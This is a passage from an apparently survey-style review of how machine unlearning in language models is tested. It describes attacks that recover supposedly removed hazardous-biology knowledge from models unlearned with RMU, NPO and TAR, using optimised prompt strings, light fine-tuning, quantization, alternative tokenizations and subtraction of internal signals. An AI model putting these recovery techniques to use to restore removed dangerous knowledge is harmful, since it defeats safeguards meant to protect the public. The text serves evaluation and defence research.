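All these bounds apply to prompts drawn at random from the same pool as the test, but attackers do not choose prompts at random. Suppose there are a million possible prompts, of which five make the model leak. A tester who tries 520 at random has about a 0.3% chance of hitting one of the five, so the test will almost certainly find no leaks. The tester can then correctly report that the leak rate is probably below 0.57%, but the rate would also be below 0.57% if 5,000 prompts leaked.

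Now suppose an attacker suspects that the model is more likely to leak the data in French than in English. If a thousand of the prompts are in French and all five leaks are among them, 520 random tries within that thousand will find at least one about 97% of the time. The model and the number of tries are the same as before, but the attacker has narrowed the search. Real attackers can also use the model's replies to decide what to try next.

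Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Unlearning*, a survey by a different group from the Feng paper above, define two separate quantities for this reason. Let ℓ(x) be the expected leakage when the model receives prompt x. The average risk is taken over a standard distribution of queries, Π. The robust risk is the highest average over a whole family of distributions, 𝒬, which might include paraphrases or translations of those queries:

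$$R = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi}\,[\ell(x)] \qquad\qquad R^{\text{rob}} = \sup_{\Pi'\in\mathcal{Q}}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\Pi'}\,[\ell(x)]$$

In the example, if each of the five prompts always leaks, the average risk is 0.0005%. If the family of attackers includes one who sends only those five prompts, the robust risk is 100%. Random testing estimates the average risk but, without further assumptions, puts no upper limit on the robust risk.

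Some researchers try to narrow the gap by using milder prompts to forecast how likely the worst one is to work. A prompt that appears to fail may still have a small chance of working. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure that chance for each test prompt, then extend the trend in the ten highest values to a much larger number of prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports similar success in using 30% of 7,725 paraphrased harmful requests to predict the risk from the other 70%.

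This improves on counting successes because a tester can detect a risk before any attack has worked. A developer could reasonably use it to predict what millions of ordinary users will find by accident. But in both studies the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source, and Jones and colleagues restrict their misuse forecasts to adversaries who do not adapt, so the forecasts do not cover someone who invents a new kind of prompt.

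### Asking the same question again

Even a single prompt can hide a leak, because chatbots usually choose each token partly at random. Many unlearning tests turn this off and make the model pick the most probable token every time, a setting known as greedy decoding. The tester then sees one answer per question, and if the forgotten fact is the model's second choice, it never appears. A user who presses "regenerate" may see it quite soon. If each answer has an independent 1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak in 100 answers is

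$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

In *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024) sample many answers to a given prompt, count the leaks and compute an upper limit on the probability that the next answer leaks. This is the exact version of the calculation behind the rule of three, extended to cases where some answers leaked. If none of 1,024 answers leaks, the 95% limit is about 0.3%. They applied the method to a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. With greedy decoding, the model seemed to have lost the knowledge, but for 38% of the questions the upper limit on leakage was above 10%. The true rates may be lower, but sampling did produce correct answers that greedy decoding had missed.

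The independence assumption is much safer here than in most red-teaming, because the tester can draw fresh answers from the same distribution. But the guarantee covers only the prompts the tester used, and Scholten and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot assess a model's outputs for every possible input. For example, a tight bound for "Who are Harry Potter's best friends?" does not apply to a crossword clue that asks for the same names.

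*Leak@k* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) measured how leakage grows with the number of answers, k, using the expected score of the most revealing of the k answers. On the TOFU benchmark, which asks about fictional authors, a small Llama model unlearned with NPO scored 21% for one answer and 75% for the best of 128. The retrained model's score also rose, from 17% to 62%. That model cannot have remembered anything about the invented authors, so presumably it guessed, or the automatic scorer accepted some loose matches. Only the difference between the two models, which grew from about 4 percentage points to 12, might be due to memory.

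The retrained model's figures also show a limit of the simple formula. If the model had a 17% chance of answering each question correctly on any one try, it would answer practically all of them correctly at least once in 128 tries. The score stopped at 62% because the chance varies from question to question, and for many it must be close to zero. A tester therefore has to apply the formula to each question separately.

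Reisizadeh and colleagues propose an unlearning method, RULE, which repeatedly samples answers during unlearning and trains the model away from any that leak. One version scored only 4% at 128 answers. That is excellent resistance to extraction by repeated questions, but it is odd by the retraining standard, because on this measure the model behaves less like the retrained model than the NPO model does.

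### When two success rates are comparable

Developers often report that an attack success rate fell after unlearning, or that one method leaves a lower rate than another. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set two conditions that together make such comparisons meaningful. The two rates must estimate quantities worth comparing, and each must do so accurately.

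Chouldechova and colleagues' main example of the first problem is a published comparison of two jailbreaking methods on a Llama 2 model, in which one scored 89% and the other 31%. The higher-scoring method could pick the best of 392 answers per request, while the other had only one. A method that works on 1% of tries has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues then sent 160 plain requests to a smaller Llama 2 model without a jailbreak. They sampled 50 answers to each at a very random setting and got at least one that counted as a success for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same model had scored 88%, although with a somewhat different judge. Much of the jailbreaks' apparent success may have come from repeated tries.

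The second problem is usually the judge. If α is the true success rate, the rate a tester should expect to measure is

$$\text{(share of real successes the judge catches)} \times \alpha \;+\; \text{(share of failures it wrongly counts)} \times (1-\alpha)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems on which attacks succeed half the time, with a judge that correctly labels about 80% of each system's answers. The measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge tends to miss successful attacks on the first system and count failed attacks as successes on the second. Using the same judge for both systems does not prevent this. They recommend reporting the judge's errors separately for each system.

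Unlearning makes the problem worse because it can change the way a model writes. In one experiment by Reisizadeh and colleagues, a model unlearned with NPO answered open questions about hazardous biology with gibberish and received a leakage score of zero. A model that had lost only its knowledge of hazardous biology could receive the same score. To tell the two apart, a tester would have to check what else each model can still do, which a table of attack success rates doesn't show.

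## Unlearning results that later tests overturned

An untried attack can always succeed in principle, but how much this matters depends on how often such attacks have succeeded in practice. Since 2024, researchers have repeatedly run different tests on unlearned models that had passed their developers' tests.

### RMU

The best-documented case is RMU, which its developers introduced in 2024 with the WMDP questions on hazardous topics. They reported that it withstood probes and GCG, an automated search for a string of tokens that gets a model to answer. They found that fine-tuning on the whole forget set restored the knowledge, so they claimed protection only against people who send prompts.

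*An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared the RMU model published by its developers with a model unlearned by NPO and one given only refusal training, which teaches a model to decline questions and is not intended to remove anything. The table gives percentage accuracy on the biology questions, on which the original model scored 64.4% and guessing would give 25%.

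| Kind of test | RMU | NPO | Refusal training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain questions | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| Reading answers from the model's middle layers | 31.8 | 38.6 | 48.2 |
| Adding an optimised string before the question | 53.9 | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Switching off a small share of the weights | 54.0 | 40.4 | 50.4 |
| Fine-tuning on five forget-set samples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| Cancelling one pattern in each layer's signals | 64.7 | 45.1 | 50.7 |

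Four of the five new tests brought RMU's score above 50%. A tester who read only the middle layers would have ranked RMU the most thorough of the three methods, but on the other four tests RMU leaked more than the model that had only learned to refuse.

Feng and colleagues describe the five fine-tuning samples as coming from the retain set, but in the original experiment they came from the forget set. The difference matters little for RMU, because ten samples from the retain set raised its score to 61.6%. The last test in the table is even stronger evidence, because it doesn't change the weights and so cannot add knowledge to the model. Łucki and colleagues measured the average difference between the internal signals of the RMU model and the original model on hazardous prompts, then subtracted it as the RMU model answered. This requires a copy of the original model, which an attacker might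 not have. A version that used only the unlearned model still reached 54.6%.

The optimised string is the most instructive case because RMU's developers had already tried this kind of attack and it had failed. RMU adds noise to the model's internal signals, which makes the standard search work poorly. Łucki and colleagues changed the search's objective and ran it on six questions, and the resulting string worked across the benchmark. The earlier attack had therefore failed because its search was poorly suited to this model. The new string did not fully restore the model, which could pick the right option in a multiple-choice test and still be unable to hold a sensible conversation. The 53.9% therefore probably overstates how much practical help a user would get.

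### Relearning from loosely related text

Fine-tuning on the forget set may partly re-teach the material. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, reduced this problem by training on text that did not contain the answers. They picked 15 WMDP questions, found public articles on the same general subjects and had a language model write background paragraphs from them. They asked 70 questions without the multiple-choice options, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 10. The original model averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent lowered this to 1.67, and training on the background paragraphs raised it to 5.2. The same training raised a model unlearned with NPO from 1, the lowest possible grade, to 5.08.

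Hu and colleagues tested unlearning on TOFU, a benchmark about fictional authors. The model had to complete a list of one author's books that began with "Promise by the Seine". Before unlearning, it correctly added "Le Petit Sultan", and afterwards it added "Tensor Law". The researchers then trained it on questions that mentioned only the first book, and it produced "Le Petit Sultan" again. That title was invented for the benchmark, so the model could hardly have guessed it. In another study, Deeb and Roger also kept the tested facts out of the retraining data and recovered 88% of the accuracy before unlearning.

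Recovery worked more than 70% of the time after light unlearning but became harder the longer the unlearning had run. On TOFU, it also became less successful when relearning ran for more than about 40 steps. A tester who used only one long relearning run, thinking it the most demanding test, could have missed much of the leak.

### Small changes to ordinary questions

Thaker, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Unlearning Benchmarks are Weak Measures of Progress*, used only coherent questions on the benchmark's own subject, of the kind an ordinary user might ask, rather than attacks in the usual sense.

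One test combined two TOFU questions, one about an author in the forget set and one about an author in the retain set. A retrained model got the first wrong and the second right. A model that had learned to refuse questions about the forget set refused both. The test was also applied to ECO, a method that leaves the weights unchanged and uses a classifier to detect forbidden questions and garble them before they reach the model. The classifier classified the pair as harmless, and the model named the author it was supposed to have forgotten.

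ECO had also scored well on WMDP, largely because its classifier had learned to detect the word "college" rather than hazardous knowledge. The testing software begins each question with a sentence naming its topic, and the names of harmless topics often contained that word. Without the introductory sentence, the classifier sorted only 37% of the questions correctly.

In their RMU experiment, nothing leaked, but the unlearning had damaged knowledge it was meant to keep. They took harmless general-knowledge questions and replaced one wrong option with the name of a virus that appears often in the forget set. The right answer was still there, but the RMU model's overall accuracy fell by 27%, compared with 12% for the original model. The standard questions had not shown this damage.

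These changes had gone untested partly because the field relies on so few benchmarks. Thaker and colleagues found that 82% of 72 unlearning papers from 2024 used separate sets of forget and retain questions. TOFU and WMDP alone appeared in 31% of them. When many methods pass the same few tests, a problem those tests miss can affect all the methods, so their successes are not independent evidence.

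### TAR and fine-tuning attacks

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced TAR, a method designed to stop the attack that had undone RMU. TAR starts from a model with an initial safeguard and repeatedly simulates an attacker who fine-tunes it for 64 steps. After each simulated attack, it adjusts the weights from before the attack so that the attack would have worked less well.

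TAR's biology version was tested against 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, with different data, learning rates and training methods. It averaged 35.2% on the hazardous biology questions afterwards. RMU averaged 64.9% under the same attacks, and the unprotected model scored 70.5%. TAR also lowered the model's general knowledge score from 67.3% to 54.7%.

Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR more widely than most developers test their own work, and they were open about its weaknesses. TAR did less well against some unusual learning rates and against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains only a small number of weights. An average across attacks also understates the danger, because an attacker can keep whichever attempt worked best.

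Later that year, Qi, Wei and colleagues (2024) re-examined claims of this kind in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and cautioned against relying too heavily on such methods in their current state. *A Few Steps Further* (2026) summarises their findings on TAR and RepNoise, another defence against fine-tuning. Repeating an attack with different random seeds was enough to overturn the original conclusions, as was changing the training software, the learning-rate schedule, the prompt template or the data. TAR had survived a long list of attacks but failed against variations that anyone fine-tuning a model might introduce by accident.

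This finding appears to conflict with the results of Che and colleagues, whose tampering attacks left TAR at 36%. Both can be correct if TAR resists some training settings and not others. But a regulator who had seen only the developers' 26 attacks and Che and colleagues' tests would have seen close agreement between them and still overestimated the protection.

*A Few Steps Further* extends the tests to six defences and argues that this kind of protection erodes as training continues. An attacker can train for more steps than the defender tested.

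### Quantization, tokenization and internal signals

Quantization, which stores weights at lower precision, can bring unlearned material back without anyone attacking the model. Suppose unlearning moves a weight from 0.52 to 0.48. If the lower-precision format allows only multiples of 0.1, both values round to 0.5 and the change disappears. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) identified this risk and tested larger learning rates, which move the weights further. This helped prevent recovery, but a large learning rate can degrade the model.

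In *DurableUn*, Khan and Sohel (2026) measured how rounding weights to 4 bits affected several unlearning methods on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. After gradient ascent, accuracy on the forget set was 0.028 at normal precision and 0.262 with rounded weights. For GradDiff, a related method, it rose from 0.008 to 0.151. GradDiff had the lowest score before rounding, so the usual test would have ranked it first. Both recoveries were partial, since methods that had failed to unlearn anything scored about 0.6.

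The result is specific to unlearning stored in an adapter, a small set of extra weights attached to the model. When Khan and Sohel merged the adapter into the model before rounding to 4 bits, the material did not come back. They also report that 8-bit rounding is harmless, but the numbers behind this look wrong. Forget-set accuracy at 8 bits is exactly zero for every method, including NPO, which scored 0.636 at normal precision and 0.613 at 4 bits. Harmless rounding should have left NPO's score roughly unchanged. Their proposed remedy keeps forget-set accuracy below 0.05 at every precision, but retain-set accuracy falls from about 0.52 to 0.045, so the model also loses nearly all the knowledge it was meant to keep.

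Splitting a question into different tokens can also bring back an answer that a model was supposed to have unlearned. A model's software normally splits a given text in one fixed way, but someone running an open-weight model can choose another. For example, "unlearning" could be split into "un" and "learning", or "unl" and "earning". In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) tried 30 alternative splits of each question on five models after researchers' tools had changed or removed the answer. On average, 38.6% of the splits brought back the old answer. By taking the most common answer across many splits, they identified the original answer 60.9% of the time, without access to the original model.

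In some of that 38.6%, the method did have an effect. In one example, 70.1% of the alternative splits gave the old answer before the change and 43.8% did afterwards. Most of the six techniques were also designed to edit facts by finding and changing the few weights that seem to hold them. Baser and colleagues left out unlearning by fine-tuning, which they found suppresses alternative splits more effectively but disturbs more of the model's other knowledge. Their figures are therefore weak evidence about RMU or NPO.

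The clearest recent measurements of internal signals come from image classifiers. In *Erased, but Not Gone*, Yong, Ong and Chan (2026) removed one class of picture from a small network and compared its internal signals with those of ten networks retrained without that class, scoring similarity from 0 to 1. Another retrained network, kept as a control, scored 0.80 on the forgotten pictures. Three unlearning methods reduced accuracy on those pictures to zero while keeping at least 97% accuracy on the rest, but the resulting networks scored 0.60, 0.52 and 0.09. The original network scored 0.58 before any unlearning, so by this measure two of these apparently successful methods made the network less like a retrained one.

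Such a gap is evidence that a network is not equivalent to a retrained one, but a network can differ from a retrained one without holding any of the removed information. Yong and colleagues therefore also ran relearning tests, in which the mismatched networks recovered the class faster. When a network falls within the range of the retrained ones, this test detects no trace of the removed data, but Yong and colleagues do not treat that as proof of complete forgetting.

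### Results that have held up better

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) tried a range of prompts on models from eight unlearning methods, and only one method, ELM, leaked badly. They rephrased the WMDP biology questions as conversations or poems, translated them, replaced the technical terms and put irrelevant text in front. Irrelevant text in another language raised ELM's accuracy from about 30% to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% for the original model. Accuracy barely changed for RMU and TAR, although TAR's model had also lost general ability, which may explain part of its resistance.

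Jang and colleagues also argue that formatting explains many earlier reports of recovered knowledge. Only 40% of RMU's replies were a single letter, as required, and those replies were right about 40% of the time. A new prompt that only gets the model to answer with a letter more often can therefore raise its score without recovering any knowledge.

Jang and colleagues describe RMU as showing robust removal. Their prompts support a narrower conclusion, because Łucki and colleagues had already reached 53.9% on an RMU model with an optimised string. Jang and colleagues also trained probes on RMU's internal signals and, like RMU's developers, found nothing useful. Several different kinds of test had thus failed to detect knowledge that was still in the model.

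In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) started with a small language model trained on English and Korean, and a second model trained only on English. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the formerly bilingual model learned it much faster, which showed that matching the English-only model's behaviour had not made it equivalent to a model never trained on Korean.

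They next trained a new model, starting from random weights, to copy the same outputs, a method called distillation. The new model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only one, probably because it copied only the behaviour, while the bilingual model had kept its old weights. Distilling an ordinary unlearned model also worked, and in some cases the copy relearned nearly as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. Distillation worked less well with RMU on arithmetic, where the unlearning itself had been poorer.

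Training a new model from random weights is expensive, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is random noise, β sets its size, and α controls how much of the old weights to discard. With a higher α, repairing the model takes more compute, but less of the unlearned knowledge can be recovered. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the compute. It also needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas filtering needs labels for all of it.

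This evidence is better than a list of failed attacks because Lee and colleagues compared each result with a model that had never seen the material, and reported the most successful of several learning rates. There is also a plausible reason for the method to work. But the language model had only 100 million parameters, and the main test was relearning. The saving is also modest for a large developer, since 60% of the cost of training a frontier model is still a very large sum.

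### What "has held so far" is worth

The credibility of an unrefuted claim depends heavily on who has tried to refute it and how. RMU and TAR both appeared in 2024, and other researchers had undermined both before the end of that year. A few months without a published refutation is therefore weak evidence that a claim is true, especially if nobody outside the developer's team has tried to refute it.

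Repeating an old test also provides much less evidence than changing it. RMU had passed an automated prompt search, and a developer would have learned almost nothing from seeing it pass the same search again. The search that succeeded was adapted to how RMU works. A useful record would show that people who understood the method had designed attacks against it, varied the settings and reported their best result.

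The attacker's budget also matters. A forum post, *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit*, estimates that 10,000 fine-tuning steps in one study of a different safeguard cost about $200. At the same price per step, the 500 steps in most of the TAR attacks would cost about $10. A safeguard that withstands a $10 attack would stop someone who is merely curious, but that is little evidence that it would stop a determined attacker. Attacks on larger models cost more, and the post says its author knew of no rigorous study of how tamper resistance changes with model size.

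### Is the record biased?

The published record probably exaggerates how often attacks succeed, because breaking a well-known method makes a good paper and failed attempts may go unpublished. Suppose researchers attack 100 unlearned models and succeed with 20. If they publish every success but only one failure in ten, readers will see 20 successes and 8 failures, an apparent success rate of 71% instead of 20%.

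There is also a bias in the other direction. Developers do publish failed attacks on their own methods, because those failures are the evidence that the method works, but they can also keep revising a method until it passes. Tamirisa and colleagues say they added some of their attacks after those attacks had broken earlier versions of TAR. This is good engineering, but it means the final score partly reflects tests the developers had already learned to pass. It is unclear which bias is larger.

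Neither bias changes the result for a model that an attack has already broken. An attack recovered biology knowledge from the RMU model, and that remains true however many unsuccessful attacks on other models went unpublished. The biases matter when someone uses the published record to estimate how likely a new, untested claim is to fail.

Studies that run the same tests on a list of methods and report every result are a better basis for that estimate. Jang and colleagues' prompts caused a large leak in one of eight methods. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks, tested on a similar list, restored most of the knowledge in seven of eight. *TamperBench* (2026) combines several kinds of tampering in one suite, including fine-tuning on harmful data, fine-tuning on harmless data and changes to internal signals. If developers ran a shared suite like this and published all the results, the record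 would include failed attacks as well as successful ones, but only for attacks in the suite.

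## Errors in the tests themselves

A successful attack does not always show that a model kept the information, because some attacks supply it through extra training or the prompt. The tester then reports a leak that did not happen. A model can also pass every check a tester runs while its weights still hold the facts that were supposed to be removed. Researchers have measured both kinds of error by running tests on models whose contents they already knew.

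### Attacks that supply the answer

Łucki and colleagues raised RMU's score on the WMDP biology questions to 53.9% by adding an optimised string of 100 tokens to each question. Feng and colleagues worked out whether a string of that length could hold the answers. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can carry

$$100 \times \log_2 32{,}000 \approx 1{,}500 \text{ bits}$$

Picking one of four options takes two bits. The test has just under 1,300 questions and the attack got about 55% of them right, so writing down those answers takes

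$$1{,}300 \times 2 \times 0.55 \approx 1{,}430 \text{ bits}$$

The string could therefore have held all the information it seemed to recover. It could hold more than was needed, because guessing alone gets a quarter of the questions right. Raising accuracy from that 25% to 55% takes at least 0.29 bits per question, or roughly 380 bits in total.

A string with room for the answers doesn't necessarily contain them. Łucki and colleagues optimised the string on six questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits, and it is hard to see how the search could have picked up the answers to nearly 1,300 others. The search also favoured strings that brought the RMU model's internal signals closer to those of the original model, which still had the biology knowledge, but it compared them on only a handful of examples.

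Feng and colleagues therefore tried to produce the effect deliberately. They trained a small Llama model on the biology test until it overfitted, meaning it had learned those particular questions. They used seven of the questions to find a prefix that worked on the overfitted model, and put it before the questions they gave to an ordinary copy of Llama. The ordinary copy's score rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Feng and colleagues conclude that a prefix can inject knowledge. But the ordinary copy had not unlearned anything, and 39.9% is well above chance, so the prefix may just have helped it use what it already knew. Testing the prefix on a model that had never learned any biology would have distinguished the two explanations.

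The evidence against another attack is much stronger. A model turns each token of a prompt into a long list of numbers. Anyone with the weights can instead feed in a list of their own, called a soft token, and adjust it until the model gives a chosen answer. Researchers had used this attack to argue that unlearning fails. In *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2025) counted how many soft tokens it took to extract answers about TOFU's fictional authors from different versions of Llama 2. On average, it took 2.95 for a version trained on TOFU, between 3.06 and 3.40 for versions put through seven unlearning methods, and 3.07 for the base model, which had never seen TOFU. None of these differences was statistically significant.

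Chen and colleagues then made the models produce random characters, which no training set would contain. One soft token was enough to produce 150 characters, and ten were enough for more than 400. A string of 150 random characters holds about 980 bits. An ordinary token from a 32,000-word vocabulary carries 15 bits, but a soft token in these models consists of 4,096 adjustable numbers, which is more than enough to encode the string. The tester must already know the answer to run the search, which then encodes that answer in the prompt. The test could still be informative if the tester optimised soft tokens on some facts and then asked about others.

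### Answer formats and accidental clues

A tester's choice of answer format can also produce a false alarm. With the optimised string, RMU scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues compared the probabilities of the letters A to D, but 26.3% when they scored the text that the model wrote. The first score is far above chance, which is evidence about what the weights contain, provided that the prompt didn't supply the answers. But the lower score confirms that the attack gave a user little practical help.

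The answer format can reverse a comparison between unlearning methods. Feng and colleagues searched for short strings that would elicit the correct answer, first as a letter and then as text. Both RMU and NPO made the letter harder to elicit than it was before unlearning. RMU also made the text harder to elicit, but NPO made it easier. A developer could make either method look better by reporting only the format that favors it.

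Relearning tests have a related problem, because a model can improve on questions about removed data without remembering anything. Feng and colleagues wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They trained Phi-1.5, which Microsoft released before TOFU existed, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on the rest. Its accuracy rose significantly, although it had no memory of these authors to recover. The questions presumably share patterns that help a model guess, and a relearning test on this benchmark would count that improvement as leakage.

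Testers may also misjudge which training text makes a relearning test demanding. They usually choose text on a subject close to the removed material. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* reanalyses an earlier benchmark and finds that similarity of sentence structure explains recovery better than similarity of subject. On the Harry Potter task, text with little connection to the subject restored about as much as closely related text, and both were about equally similar in sentence structure to the removed text. Feng and colleagues also found that relearning tended to need fewer examples when the tester's data had the same format as the unlearning data. A tester who doesn't know how the developer unlearned the model could therefore choose a weak test and pass a model that a better-informed tester would fail.

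### Training on some facts and testing others

Deeb and Roger designed their relearning test so that the tester cannot teach the model the answers. They collect independent facts, meaning that someone who knew all but one of them, and the rest of the training data, still couldn't guess the missing one. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't help anyone guess that Pac-Man came out in 1980. They split the facts at random into five groups of 157 and apply the unlearning method to all five. They then retrain the model on four groups and ask it about the fifth.

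If the unlearning only taught the model to suppress facts of this kind in general, retraining on 628 of them may undo this suppression and bring back the other 157. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts from plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They tried six learning rates and kept the best result, as an attacker would.

Finding independent facts takes a lot of work. The biology and cyber-security parts of WMDP contain 3,260 questions, but many test a skill or rely on the same information as another question. Deeb and Roger filtered them aggressively and kept 785.

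They measured the result with a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

For facts that the model had learned in its original pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% for all three methods tested: RMU, gradient difference (gradient ascent on the forget set combined with ordinary training on the retain set) and training on random wrong answers. The rate slightly overstates recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge had still survived. If the original model scored 60% on four-option questions, an 88% recovery rate would mean a score of 53%, which is about four-fifths of the original model's accuracy above chance. On a set of historical dates, accuracy after retraining stayed high even when RMU was strong enough to reduce the model's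 other knowledge to the level of guessing.

The results differed for randomly generated birthdays, which Deeb and Roger had taught the model by fine-tuning. RMU's recovery rate was still high, but the other two methods' rates were below 35%. A model that had never learned the birthdays reached 31.2% after the same retraining, so those two methods may have left almost none of the birthdays in the model. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, benchmarks such as TOFU, which also teach the facts by fine-tuning, make unlearning look more thorough than it would be on knowledge from pretraining.

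An earlier version of the paper got this result wrong because the name generator had produced a few duplicates. The same name appeared with different birthdays, and retraining seemed to recover the information whichever removal method had been used. After a conference reviewer asked about duplicate names, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. The duplicates had made these two methods look less effective than they were.

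A low recovery rate is only informative if the test would have found hidden facts. To check this, Deeb and Roger deliberately hid birthdays in a model, using a method that made certain it still contained them. They trained the model on the birthdays, changing only the first half of its layers, until it answered 98% correctly. Then they froze those layers and ran the unlearning on the second half alone, so the weights trained on the birthdays did not change. Retraining then raised accuracy from 35% to 83%.

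Even so, Deeb and Roger state that the test does not guarantee removal, because it could miss facts that a method had hidden separately. The test also does not work for skills. Programming, for example, does not divide into independent facts, so retraining a model on some programming exercises would also teach it to do the others.

### Models that pass while keeping the facts

Yang and Yeung (2026), in *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, made the most systematic attempt so far to measure false clearances. They taught invented facts to nine small language models from five families, using five random seeds for each model, which gave 45 combinations, or "cells". In each cell, the original model learned four facts to forget and four to keep, and a retrained model went through the same training without the four to forget. They then used several unlearning methods to produce 820 candidates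 across the cells.

Yang and Yeung first judged the candidate models in a common way, by comparing their answers with the retrained model's on the phrasings used in training. Many candidates that did well on this comparison still retained the facts. When the questions were rephrased, these candidates gave the correct answers a log-probability that was on average 2.82 nats higher than a model that had never learned them would have given. A nat is a logarithmic unit, and this difference corresponds to a probability about 17 times higher. Methods such as NPO had mostly suppressed the phrasings they trained on. A tester who has a retrained model can therefore still clear a model wrongly by testing only the phrasings used in training.

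Yang and Yeung's own screen needs no retrained model. It compares the forgotten facts with similar invented facts that no model has ever seen. For each fact, the tester measures how surprising the correct answer is to the unlearned model and subtracts how surprising it was to the base model, before any of the facts were taught:

$$\Delta = -\log p_{\text{unlearned}}(\text{answer}) + \log p_{\text{base}}(\text{answer})$$

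If the facts are gone, the values of Δ for the forgotten facts should look like those for the unseen ones. If the values for the forgotten facts are consistently lower, those answers are still too easy for the model, and it fails the screen.

A test with too few unseen facts may be unable to reject any candidate. With four forgotten and four unseen facts, there are only 70 possible rankings of the two groups, so even the ranking that most strongly suggests retained data would occur by chance once in 70 times. The screen examined up to 20 candidates per cell and, to allow for that many chances of a false rejection, required a ranking rarer than one in 400. It therefore passed all 820 candidates, regardless of what they retained. With 16 unseen facts instead of four, there are 4,845 possible rankings, and the screen rejected 498 of the same 820.

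Yang and Yeung then checked the improved screen on models whose contents they knew, using question templates they had kept out of all earlier work.

| Model | Are the facts in it? | Rejected by the screen |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | Yes | 45 of 45 cells |
| Retrained model | No | 1 of 45 |
| Router that sends questions about the forgotten subjects to the base model | Yes | 35 of 45 |
| Original model with the answers suppressed | Yes | 17 of 45 |

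The screen was almost perfect on the original and retrained models, which are the easy cases. To make the suppressed model, Yang and Yeung left the weights unchanged and subtracted 10 from the score of each token in the forgotten answers just before the model chose its output. This makes those tokens about 22,000 times less likely relative to the rest. The screen only checks whether a model is too likely to produce the forgotten answers, so it doesn't flag one that is far too unlikely to produce them.

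Further checks compared the model's outputs with those of the retrained model, and they caught most of these cases because the penalty usually made the answers too unlikely. But in 12 of the 45 cells, the penalty happened to leave the answers about as likely as they were for the retrained model, and the suppressed model passed every output-only check. Yang and Yeung used the same penalty throughout, so a developer who adjusted it for each model could probably pass the checks more often. Yang and Yeung expect a relearning test to detect the suppression, since a model that still has the facts should relearn them at once.

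Lee and colleagues, whose bilingual model relearned Korean quickly after imitating an English-only model, found the same pattern in arithmetic. They took a model that could multiply and divide and trained it to match the outputs of one that had learned only addition and subtraction. The outputs matched almost perfectly, but the first model relearned multiplication and division much faster than the second learned them.

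### A standard that the retrained model failed

Yang and Yeung also made the opposite error and caught it. They had planned to certify a candidate if it passed the screen and stayed within two fixed limits. Its loss on the four retained facts could be at most 0.5 nats, and after a tester retaught it the forgotten facts, its outputs on other material had to return to within 0.5 nats of the original model's. Only 3 of the 820 candidates met this standard, which looked like strong evidence against unlearning methods.

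They then applied the standard to the retrained model, and it passed in only 1 of 45 cells. Even the original model, which had not undergone any unlearning, exceeded the limit on the retained facts in 41 cells and the other limit in 31. Almost any candidate would have failed, however good, because these small models had never learned the facts well enough to meet the first limit, and the extra training in the second check changed every model's outputs.

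Yang and Yeung replaced the fixed limits with ones based on the retrained model, allowing for differences between repeated retraining runs. Under the new limits, 38 candidates passed, in 15 cells. But 29 of them came from the Qwen family, which had the loosest limits because its retrained models varied most. When Yang and Yeung applied the tolerance from the family with the tightest limits to all the models, only four candidates passed. Setting limits separately for each family would thus make it easier for a developer with an erratic training process to get a certificate.

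### How much forgetting is enough?

The screen is based on the assumption that a forgotten fact should be as surprising to the model as one it never learned. This is reasonable for random invented facts, but not for facts that the retained data imply, as in the family that Wu and colleagues invented.

Suppose two unlearned models give identical readings on all of the tester's measurements. The first model's retained data contain no information about the removed fact, so it should be completely ignorant of that fact. The second model's retained data imply the fact, so a model retrained on only those data would still find the answer fairly easy. The tester has to treat the two models alike, even though the right amount of forgetting is different. Yang and Yeung prove that, under certain assumptions, a tester without a retrained model can reliably pick out a good candidate if and only if the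 measurements determine how much a retrained model would have forgotten. The theorem covers the measurements in their procedure, including the results of teaching the facts again. It does not address what a tester could do by inspecting the weights or the training process.

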